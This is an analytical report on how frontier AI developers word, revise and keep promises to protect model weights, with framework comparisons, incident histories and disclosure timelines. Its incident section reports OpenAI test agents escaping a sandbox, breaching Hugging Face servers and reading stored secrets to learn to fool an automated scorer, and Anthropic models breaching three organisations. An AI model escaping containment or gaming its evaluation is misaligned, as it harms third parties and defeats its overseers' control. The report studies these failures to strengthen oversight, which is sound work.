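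Stelling and colleagues warn that their method may underrate a company with strong security and a short policy, or overrate one that writes detailed commitments and ignores them. Their scores also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues had assessed.

### Estimates of developers' current security levels

None of these ratings places a company on RAND's scale. The closest substitute is still Thiergart's informal estimate from May 2025, which put most frontier developers between SL2 and SL3. She works with engineers from some of these companies, so she may well be right. But her estimate is well over a year old, and her work on the SL5 draft gives her a reason to emphasise how far companies still have to go.

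Public evidence can't confirm the estimate. RAND's SL3 requires an insider threat programme, and at the end of 2024 only one of the 16 companies, Anthropic, had published evidence of having one. An outsider therefore couldn't have confirmed that any of the other 15 met SL3. Even for Anthropic, public evidence covered only a few of SL3's many requirements.

Company documents can make a security level look more certain than it is. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels to describe the security it recommends for models with particular capabilities, not to report an audited finding about its current systems. Anthropic's ASL-3 is a category in its own policy and is not the same as RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

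An industry average would also be a poor guide to any one developer. An assessor with only public evidence should record a developer's security level as unknown. If a decision can't wait, the assessor can fairly summarize Thiergart's estimate as "probably SL2 to SL3, low confidence", as long as they include its source and date.

### A scoring sheet for a promise

Five questions are enough for a first judgement of a promise to protect weights. Each is worth up to two points.

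| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which weights does it cover? | It doesn't specify | Certain models | Certain models and every copy of them, including backups and versions saved during training |
| Which attackers should it stop? | It names none | A broad type, such as insiders | A defined class, such as OC3, with any exceptions |
| What would break it? | Nothing an assessor could demonstrate | Failing to use a named safeguard | Missing a measurable target |
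| Who has checked it? | Nobody | The company, in a published report | An independent examiner, who has published the result |
| What happens if the company breaks it? | Nothing | The company must disclose the breach | An outside body can order a remedy or impose a penalty |

The 2023 promise gets one point for each of the first three questions and none for the last. A signatory that has published an account of its weight security gets one more point, for a total of four out of ten. The longer version of Larkfield's claim, which its auditor tested, gets six. It loses points because it doesn't specify an attacker or a consequence for failure.

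Larkfield's claim was also false. The total score shows how easily outsiders could discover a broken promise, so a reader who finds a high score should also read the examiner's result.

### What developers can safely publish

A developer can answer most of these questions without helping a thief. A fact is usually safe to publish if a competent attacker would already assume it, or couldn't use it to choose a target or avoid detection. The following facts should normally pass that test:

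- **The intended attackers:** the strongest class the company aims to stop, and any it excludes. Anthropic already publishes something similar.
- **The number of people with access:** a ceiling, such as "fewer than 50", that includes contractors and administrators but gives no names or job titles.
- **Approval:** whether copying weights always takes at least two people.
- **Insider threats:** whether a detection programme covers everyone with access to weights, without explaining what triggers an alert.
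- **Coverage:** the share of all stored copies that the latest audit examined, without their locations.
- **Testing:** who carried out the last attempt to steal a dummy file, when it took place and whether it succeeded.
- **Findings:** how many serious faults the auditor found and how many the company has fixed.

A company that discovers a security weakness, such as one administrator acting alone being able to copy the weights, should fix it first and then publish both the original finding and the repair.

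Some details should stay private, including the names of staff with access, network diagrams, software versions and unfixed faults. A developer can safely state that its limit on outgoing data would make copying the weights take at least a year, because the hardware enforces the limit whether or not a thief knows about it. But the developer shouldn't reveal how much unusual traffic sets off an alarm, since a thief could then stay just below that amount.

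## How developers word and revise their own security policies

Developers put most of their public promises about weight security in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which quotes 12 of these frameworks side by side, found a clause on protecting weights in 11 of them. Ratings such as SaferAI's score how detailed these clauses are. Anyone relying on a clause also needs to know when it takes effect, which thieves it covers and who can set it aside.

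The table compares five developers' clauses as they stood in December 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its framework, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have revised theirs. The entries on who oversees and decides at OpenAI come from its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*.

| Developer | What triggers stronger security | Attackers covered and left out | RAND level | Who checks | Who can relax the rule |
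|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction | Covers activists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state attacks; leaves out sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | None required | Management, with plans for independent audits and tests | Anthropic, by revising the policy |
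| OpenAI, version 2 | A "High" or "Critical" rating in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Specifies no strongest attacker | None required | An internal advisory group, with a board committee overseeing decisions | OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the group's advice |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Any of five capability levels, from help with weapons to automated AI research | Those at the matching RAND level; leaves out stronger ones | SL2, SL3 or SL4, as a recommendation | Nobody named in the clause | Google DeepMind |
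| Meta | A "High" or "Critical" risk rating for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons | Specifies no strongest attacker | None required | Nobody named in the clause | Meta, which judges what is "commercially practicable" |
| xAI | No trigger; the clause describes current security | Covers motivated non-state actors; leaves out states | None required | Nobody named in the clause | xAI, which decides what is "appropriate" |

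All five developers can relax their own rules. A California law now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but they still write those frameworks themselves.

### Triggers the developer declares

Most of these clauses take effect only when the developer decides a model has crossed a threshold, and several thresholds compare the model with the developer's own staff. Anthropic's threshold for automated research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Google DeepMind's highest threshold is the ability to automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost. An outsider who can only use the finished model cannot run either test.

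The developer may also struggle to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold. But Anthropic (2026) added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. Unlike an unexplained decision, such a report gives outsiders reasoning they can examine and dispute.

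OpenAI's rule for Critical models also applies to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that rating. This gives it an advantage over most such rules, because protection has to be ready before testing is finished.

### Attackers left out of scope

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both tighten security when a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, but they aim to stop different kinds of thieves. Google DeepMind recommends SL2, which is meant to stop a lone professional but not a well-resourced terrorist group. Anthropic designed its standard to stop organised criminals and terrorists too. SL2 looks too low, because terrorists would have an obvious use for such a model.

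A developer can reasonably exclude some attackers from those it promises to stop, since no company can stop everyone and admitting the limits helps customers and governments plan. OpenAI's and Meta's clauses are harder to judge because they don't specify how strong an attacker the defences should withstand. If a foreign intelligence service stole Meta's weights, nobody could tell from the clause whether Meta had broken it.

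Meta's security promise is also weaker for its most dangerous models. For High-risk models, Meta promises protections to prevent hacking and theft, but for Critical models it promises them only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta could therefore cite the cost of a safeguard as a reason to leave it out.

As worded, xAI's promise about insiders is the broadest, because it covers non-state actors, which include dishonest employees unless a government is behind the theft. xAI also promises measures against customers who collect a model's reasoning to train an imitation. But the clause doesn't describe how xAI protects its weights, so readers can't check its claim that the protection is "sufficient".

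### Standards that developers follow in part

A clause in Google DeepMind's policy uses security levels as "goals/principles in line with the RAND framework". It adopts the goal of each level but does not commit the company to the list of measures that RAND sets as the benchmark.

Magic, a company that builds AI for software development, promises measures "based on recommendations in" RAND's 2024 report. It describes only two broad measures, hardening the security of weights and code and restricting access within the company, while RAND's lists are far longer. Magic's description is accurate, but it would also be accurate if a company had adopted only a tenth of RAND's measures.

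A developer could make such a reference useful by publishing which measures it has adopted and why it rejected the others. Companies with an ISO 27001 certificate already prepare a statement like this for their assessors.

### Conditions tied to competitors

OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The option has conditions, but OpenAI decides whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for a model that can automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt this level. Meta sets its thresholds by what a model would "uniquely enable", so a competitor's release could lower the risk rating of an unchanged Meta model.

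This approach makes some sense for misuse, because one company's refusal to give dangerous help achieves less if a competitor already gives it to anyone who asks. It makes less sense for theft, because a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards, which is useful even if a similar model is available through an API. If developers all wait for one another, they may also never start on protections that take years to build.

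OpenAI's own threshold for biological and chemical weapons avoids the problem by comparing the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021. A competitor's release doesn't change that baseline, so an assessor can apply the same test every year.

### How Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard changed

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and published eight versions of it between September 2023 and May 2026. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a pair of standards for more dangerous models, one against misuse and the other, the security standard, against theft of the weights. Under version 2.2, a model met the security standard if Anthropic judged itself "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal the weights. Anthropic had to model the threats, align with industry security frameworks, document how partners that host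 its models would meet the same criteria, and develop plans for audits, though read literally this did not require it to carry out the audits.

In October 2024, alongside version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic published a more concrete list of planned security measures. They included requiring several people to approve access to model weights, making that access temporary rather than permanent, planting fake weights as a trap for intruders, and searching for listening devices. Anthropic described the list as non-binding. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of that version, one commenter thought the company was unlikely to stick to the original policy's ASL-3 security commitments.

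Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic called it a minor revision, and it amended a single footnote. The earlier standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders as two separate groups.

| Insider | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsophisticated, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
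| Sophisticated, acting alone | Covered | Left out |
| Unsophisticated, recruited or coerced by a state | Covered | Left out |
| Highly sophisticated and compromised by a state | Left out | Left out |

Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The standard that took effect was narrower than the one the company had published at the start of the month. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had prepared the ASL-3 safeguards because it expected its next models to be more likely to need them.

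ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, and how much this matters depends on who counts as sophisticated. If the term includes senior researchers who work with the weights every day, ASL-3 does not cover some of the people best placed to steal them. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop such people, so ASL-3 is weaker than SL3 against insiders.

The public log records the change but gives no reason. Anthropic may have decided that no company could honestly claim to stop such people, in which case the narrower wording was more accurate. The exclusion also doesn't show that Anthropic stopped defending against them, since several measures planned in 2024 would hinder any insider. But if a sophisticated employee had stolen the weights in June 2025, Anthropic could have said it had still met its standard.

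### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In December 2025, before Anthropic's change, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 frameworks, including those of every developer in the table except xAI.

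The rewrite, which removed the pledge, came two weeks after Anthropic conceded that it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached its research threshold. Anthropic therefore removed the pledge as it was becoming more likely to apply. The timing doesn't show that the difficulty led to the removal, and a comprehensive rewrite must have taken longer than two weeks.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models it has released. In the post introducing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described the policy as an attempt to deal with risks that don't exist when the company writes the rules but could emerge quickly. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*, Anthropic thought the old version had sped up its work on ASL-3 and encouraged other developers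 to adopt similar frameworks, but found it harder than expected to decide when a model had crossed a threshold. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* adds that the new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since given a broader reason for not stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he wants the industry to slow down, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

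Critics see the rewrite as a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who listed it among the decisions that made him question what Anthropic stands for. He thinks the company abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei answered with his own list of decisions, including the delayed release of the Mythos model, and thezvi accepts that these required sacrifices.

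In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, and it may extend the delay in January, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports. The new policy evidently allows Anthropic to slow down, and version 3.1 states explicitly that the company remains free to pause. But Anthropic could have skipped the delay without breaking any promise. Amodei's examples are evidence of how the company has behaved, but Calvin's objection matters more for judging a commitment because it concerns what the company would have to do under more pressure.

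Some later changes made the policy stronger. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer. This gives someone other than the company's managers a say in who checks its work.

### OpenAI's conditions for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework lists six kinds of security practice for High models, such as access management and defence in depth. For Critical models, it requires "additional safeguards" during development but gives no similar list. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

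Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August that GPT-6 Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. The finished rewrite does not appear to have been available by then, so outsiders had no published list to judge the safeguards against.

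OpenAI did impose conditions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened network access, permissions and sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment). It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Since OpenAI accepted that much overhead, it is probably doing more than rewriting its documents.

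OpenAI introduced these conditions after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, and they deal mainly with what a model might do. Sandboxes and network limits also make it harder to take the weights out. But these measures don't show how many employees can copy Astra, or whether OpenAI could stop a spy among them.

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing the framework for it.

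By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and described staged reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. As access widens, it relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

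The account is weaker on who conducts the reviews. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. If "may" means that the group reviews only some decisions, a team could approve its own model without breaking the rule. Writing "must" instead would have required the group to review every decision, although the group is still inside the company.

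### Which statements an outsider could check

Some claims by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are open to a partial check from outside. Others would need an examiner on the premises.

| Claim | What an outsider can check | What still rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 in May 2025 | The old text, the new text and a marked-up comparison | Whether its actual defences changed |
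| Anthropic met a roadmap goal for finding attacks on its safeguards by 6 October 2026 | The original wording, the target date of 1 January 2027 and Anthropic's account of the result | The test data |
| Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues | Almost nothing | How serious they were and how many remain |
| OpenAI requires a safety review before each stage | Whether it released or held back a model | Whether the review took place and what it found |
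| OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access | Only a public failure | How it has configured the network |
| OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds | Nothing, though an invited examiner could time it | The speed and reliability of the system |
| xAI could stop a motivated non-state thief | Only a public theft | Everything else |

Business Today reports the figure of 18,000 and says that Anthropic has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights. The restricted environments seem more relevant to theft. A large number of repairs can mean that a company is careful, that it had a lot to repair, or both. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from IT之家, gives the 35-second figure and says that OpenAI built the control into the systems that run its models, so individual research teams don't have to add their own.

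OpenAI's four outside assessors may be able to check some of the staged reviews, since OpenAI says their work complements its safety cases. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Those messages might show whether a review was a real argument or a formality. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

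It also matters which document a reader checks, because a promise in one may be missing from another. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match new legal requirements. Its Preparedness Framework still contains practices that go beyond the law. Calvin claims that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, and that the compliance framework contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company.

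Comparing versions is easiest when the developer marks the changes. Anthropic does this for four of its seven revisions, including the May 2025 footnote, but not for the complete rewrites in versions 2.0 and 3.0. Readers who want to know what those rewrites removed have to compare the full texts.

### The case for flexible policies

Anthropic's first year under its own policy shows how a rigid rule can fail. The company had promised to evaluate its models every three months and to allow a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late because its staff needed the time to test the models properly, and that existing methods could not predict the safety margin with confidence. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. If a law had fixed the interval at three months, Anthropic would have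 had to choose between worse tests and a penalty.

A developer can also correct its own wording quickly. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and the company clarified both within 37 days. NIST, by contrast, expected to need a year or more to finalize a draft overlay. Security measures also become outdated, which is Google DeepMind's stated reason for not setting fixed measures at each level.

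These are good reasons to let developers change their methods and repair unclear rules, but weaker reasons to let a developer reduce the set of attackers it promises to stop just before the promise takes effect. A framework could allow both kinds of change but delay any that weakens protection, for example by 90 days, and require the company to publish its reasons when the delay begins. With a 90-day delay, the narrower ASL-3 would have applied from 12 August 2025, and Anthropic would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the old wording or wait.

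Such a delay might have forced Anthropic to hold back a useful model because of insiders that no developer knows how to stop. Someone would also have to decide which changes weaken protection, and that isn't always obvious. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model", which could make the rule stricter for some models and looser for others. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could judge such changes, since it already approves the outside reviewers.

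## What security incidents revealed about the promises

Even if developers had to give notice before weakening their policies, outsiders wouldn't know whether the developers were following those policies. Security incidents provide some evidence, because they show which protections failed and how the company responded.

News reports often describe three different failures as an AI company being "hacked". Outsiders may get into the company's systems, someone may take a copy of the weights, or the company's own models may get out of their test environment. A control that prevents one of these failures may not prevent the others. Some events involve more than one. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI had failed to contain its models and Hugging Face had failed to keep out an intruder.

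### Outsiders who got in

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report based on two anonymous sources. OpenAI's executives told staff that April, but not the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The executives may have been right, but they did not consult the agencies best placed to check.

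The theft didn't break OpenAI's White House commitments, because OpenAI made them only afterward, in July 2023. The commitment on weights wouldn't have covered the theft anyway, since the hacker took algorithmic insights. An audit of weight storage would also have missed the forum. An auditor who asked researchers where they discuss their work would probably have found the forum, but would have needed a penetration test to learn whether a hacker could get in.

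Some employees thought the problem went beyond the forum. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. If so, OpenAI fell short of even ISL2 on RAND's scale for insights. ISL2 limits insights to the teams that need them.

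In October 2026, the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven. OpenAI's spokesperson cited the company's recent actions as evidence that its security programme was working. Finding the recorder is some evidence for that, since RAND expects searches for hidden devices from SL3 upwards, but one discovery doesn't show how many devices the searches miss.

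On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, and limited access to about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private chat group started using it the same day. Bloomberg reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access two weeks later (relayed in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

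Bloomberg learned of the access from a source who provided screenshots and a live demonstration, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating and, according to The Next Web, had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment. It didn't say whether it had already noticed the access. If the group was still using the model after two weeks, Anthropic had either missed the access or failed to stop it.

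The group could use Mythos but is not known to have obtained its weights, so the incident breached Anthropic's own limit on access rather than its promise to protect weights. An audit that covered contractors would probably have found the weakness. The auditor could have checked the accounts using the model against the list of people approved to use it.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. Even if only 2,000 people had access and each had a one in 1,000 chance of sharing it, the chance that at least one would is about 86%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have obtained the model, but that doesn't follow. The chat group had help from someone with legitimate access, and others may not have had such help.

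*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting models used inside AI companies, adds two lapses from March 2026. Anthropic exposed information about Mythos through a misconfigured publishing system and accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. The essay treats the run of lapses as evidence of poor basic security, yet places frontier developers at roughly SL3. Both could be true. A company can protect its model weights well even if its website is poorly secured, so the lapses are only weak evidence of how well the weights are protected.

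These cases show that a standard should cover the places where researchers talk, as well as the servers that hold the weights. For a restricted model, it should also limit the number of users, including staff at contractors and partner companies. The developer should check daily that only approved users are using the model. An assessor can test this check by creating an unapproved account and timing how long it keeps working.

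### Models that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in an environment meant to have no internet access, but the models got out. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems.

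Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI didn't know either. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only on 20 July and made this public the next day.

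OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw agents exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to the agents but decided that the test could continue.
- **5 July:** The security team opened an incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. It fixed the faults it knew about, and testing resumed.

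In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explained that the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. The monitoring tool had worked two weeks before the break-in, so a rule that required OpenAI to monitor its agents would have made little difference unless OpenAI also had a rule about when to stop.

OpenAI probably did not break a written promise. Its rule on safeguards during development covers only models that it rates, or expects to rate, Critical, and it did not designate any model Critical until after the break-in. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that a company may never evaluate some internal models against its thresholds, so a rule that depends on a rating may never apply to them.

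An auditor would probably have missed the flaws that the agents exploited, because nobody had known about them. But an auditor could have noticed that the "isolated" environment relied on a shared service with its own internet connection, which the SL5 draft forbids for its most sensitive models. An auditor who visited in June, interviewed the testing team and read the alerts could also have discovered that agents were already getting out. A SOC 2 report on ChatGPT would not have helped, because its boundary wouldn't have included the test environment.

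Other developers then reported their own failures. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios reports that Meta also admitted its models had hacked real systems during testing, and Google has made a similar disclosure. An auditor can find a misconfigured test more easily than an unknown flaw, by comparing the intended settings with the real ones.

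Outside investigators examined only part of the OpenAI case. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research looked at events from 7 to 13 July, but not the warnings in May and June. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own account of its mistakes, although OpenAI did disclose several embarrassing ones.

OpenAI first described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. Within that week, the investigators, METR and Redwood, told Forlini that the agents already knew how to generate the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training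 data.

The main lesson for a standard is that containment rules should apply to every model a developer tests for dangerous abilities, regardless of its rating or whether the developer plans to release it. Before each such test, someone outside the testing team should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. If a model escapes, the staff on call should have to stop the test, and only a named senior person outside the project should be able to restart it. When one developer reports an escape, the others should have a fixed time to search their own records for similar cases.

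### How long disclosure took

The delays below run from the first known access to the first disclosure. Fortune (2024) gives the date of the New York Times report on OpenAI, and Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) gives the dates for Mythos.

| Incident | First access | First disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in OpenAI's messaging systems | Early 2023 | 4 July 2024, by the New York Times | At least 14 months |
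| Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 21 April 2026, by Bloomberg | 14 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 16 July 2026, by Hugging Face | 5 days |
| OpenAI's role in that break-in | 11 July 2026 | 21 July 2026, by OpenAI | 10 days |
| OpenAI's agents reaching the internet without permission | 26 May 2026 | 5 August 2026, by OpenAI staff at a conference | 71 days |
| Anthropic's models breaching three organisations | April 2026 | 30 July 2026, by Anthropic | At least 91 days for the earliest |
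| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 10 September 2026, to the Australian government | 84 days |

A long delay before disclosure can mean that a company was slow to detect a breach or slow to report it. OpenAI took nine days to discover its role in the 2026 Hugging Face break-in and one more day to publish it. In 2023, it knew about the hacker by April but did not disclose the breach for more than a year. A duty to report within three days of discovery would have greatly shortened the 2023 delay but barely changed the 2026 one. A standard therefore needs to measure both the time from access to detection and the time from detection to disclosure.

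The Medicare dates don't show how those 84 days divide between the two. Either way, the government had no reason to examine its records, replace credentials or warn patients until someone told it. A developer should tell the owner of an affected system before it tells the public, even if it is still investigating. Publication can reasonably wait until the fault is fixed, because other attackers could exploit it, but that doesn't justify delaying notice to the owner.

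First statements can also be incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That was true of the 19 July alert, but the company's full report, which described the missed warnings, came 36 days later. Anyone who read only the first statement would have overestimated OpenAI's monitoring. A standard should require a prompt first notice, followed by a fuller report that includes every earlier alert and what staff did about it.

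### Whether anyone has stolen private weights

None of these incidents is known to have involved theft of a frontier developer's private weights. The best-known weight leaks are still the Meta and Mistral cases that RAND counted. No frontier developer appears to have confirmed that a foreign state has stolen its private weights.

NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. He knows how the companies vet their staff, so his criticism of weak vetting deserves attention. But NDTV gives no evidence for the figure, and even a spy inside a company may not have access to its model weights.

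In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based AI companies of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The companies allegedly used answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to reproduce some of the models' abilities. This might suggest that the companies didn't have the models' weights, since having them would reduce the need to collect answers. A state could still have stolen the weights and kept them from the companies, because wider use would make the theft easier to discover.

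The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. In the 2023 intrusion, the Mythos case and the Hugging Face break-in, someone other than the developer told the public first, twice a newspaper with inside sources and once the victim. A theft of weights may have no outside victim to report it, and RAND's experts pointed out that top-level state attacks rarely become public.

Suppose a developer detects half of all thefts, and 30% of detected thefts become public. Each theft then has a 15% chance of becoming public, so after three independent thefts there is still about a 61% chance (0.85³) that the public has heard of none of them. These figures are only illustrative, but a developer would need to be much better at detecting thefts, and much more open about them, before a lack of reported thefts was strong evidence that none had happened.

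The absence of reported weight thefts gives some reassurance about OC2 and OC3 attackers, but very little about OC5. A criminal who sold or published the weights would probably attract attention, and so would a company that offered a suspiciously similar model. But an intelligence service that ran the model only on its own computers could stay hidden for years.

The July break-in is also relevant to the theft of model weights, although OpenAI's summary doesn't list weights among the things its agents reached. The agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and a human intruder with the same access might have looked for weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data through its network, whereas SL4 would require limiting it through hardware. An intruder who controlled the network might be able to lift Anthropic's limit,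 so the difference matters most when other defences have already failed.

A standard can make the absence of reported thefts more informative. It could require each developer to keep records for several years of every large transfer out of the systems that hold model weights, because a theft may come to light long after it happened. Once a year, a senior executive would sign a statement to the government listing any known or suspected copying of the weights, or confirming that the company had found none. The statement should include the result of the latest test attempt to steal a dummy file and whether the security team noticed it. If the team missed a test theft of several terabytes, the government would have little reason to be reassured by a report of no real thefts.

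## What laws and government agreements require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to follow what they publish. No law in these states requires a developer to certify each year that nobody has copied its weights. The European Union imposes a more direct security duty, and six American companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

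An auditable obligation needs criteria, evidence, an examiner and a consequence. None of these laws and agreements has all four for weight security. Illinois's law will come closest once yearly audits begin in 2028, but the auditors will have to judge each developer against rules that the developer wrote.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty covers data centres as well as weights, and it applies whatever the developer's own policy says. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

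The Act doesn't define "adequate", so a developer at SL2 and another at SL4 could both claim to comply. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Article 92 gives those evaluators access to the model, including its source code, but doesn't mention inspecting a data centre. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines began a year later.

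The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. This is closer to RAND's approach than anything in the American laws. But "non-state" covers both a lone hacker and a crime syndicate, so it is unclear whether the minimum is nearer SL2 or SL3.

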